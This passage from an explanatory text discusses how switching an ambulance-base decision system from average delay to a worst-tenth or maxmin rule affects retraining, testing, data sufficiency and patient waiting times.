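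Maps and records of past calls are still useful after the decision rule changes, but how much the designers have to retrain depends on how they built the system. If the predictor gives only the average delay for each base, they must train it to predict the possible delays and their probabilities. If a single network chooses the base, they will probably have to retrain it with a new objective. A predictor that already gives the full distribution works unchanged for the worst-tenth rule, but not for maxmin expected utility.

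Even an unchanged predictor needs new tests, because the new rule may depend on forecasts that used to be unimportant. Suppose the true probabilities are 8% for a crash and 2% for a flood. The city centre still has the lowest average delay, but the hill replaces the ring road as the best base under the worst-tenth rule, with 17.2 minutes against the ring road's 20. Records of 1,000 nights may not be enough to estimate the flood risk precisely, since they could easily contain from 4 to 16 floods if the true probability were 1%. The old program also kept the ambulance in the city centre, so the service has little evidence of how long journeys from the hill take.

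The engineers should then test the whole program over complete nights, because if it recalculates every hour, it may keep changing its plan and send the ambulance back and forth. They should also add a scenario in which every road is closed and all three bases have a delay of 60 minutes. The longest delay is then the same at every base, so minimising it does not favour the hill. They can also use the records to estimate how much longer patients would wait under the new rule. By the figures in the table, the average wait would increase by 1.8 minutes with the ambulance on the ring road and 4.6 minutes with it on the hill.
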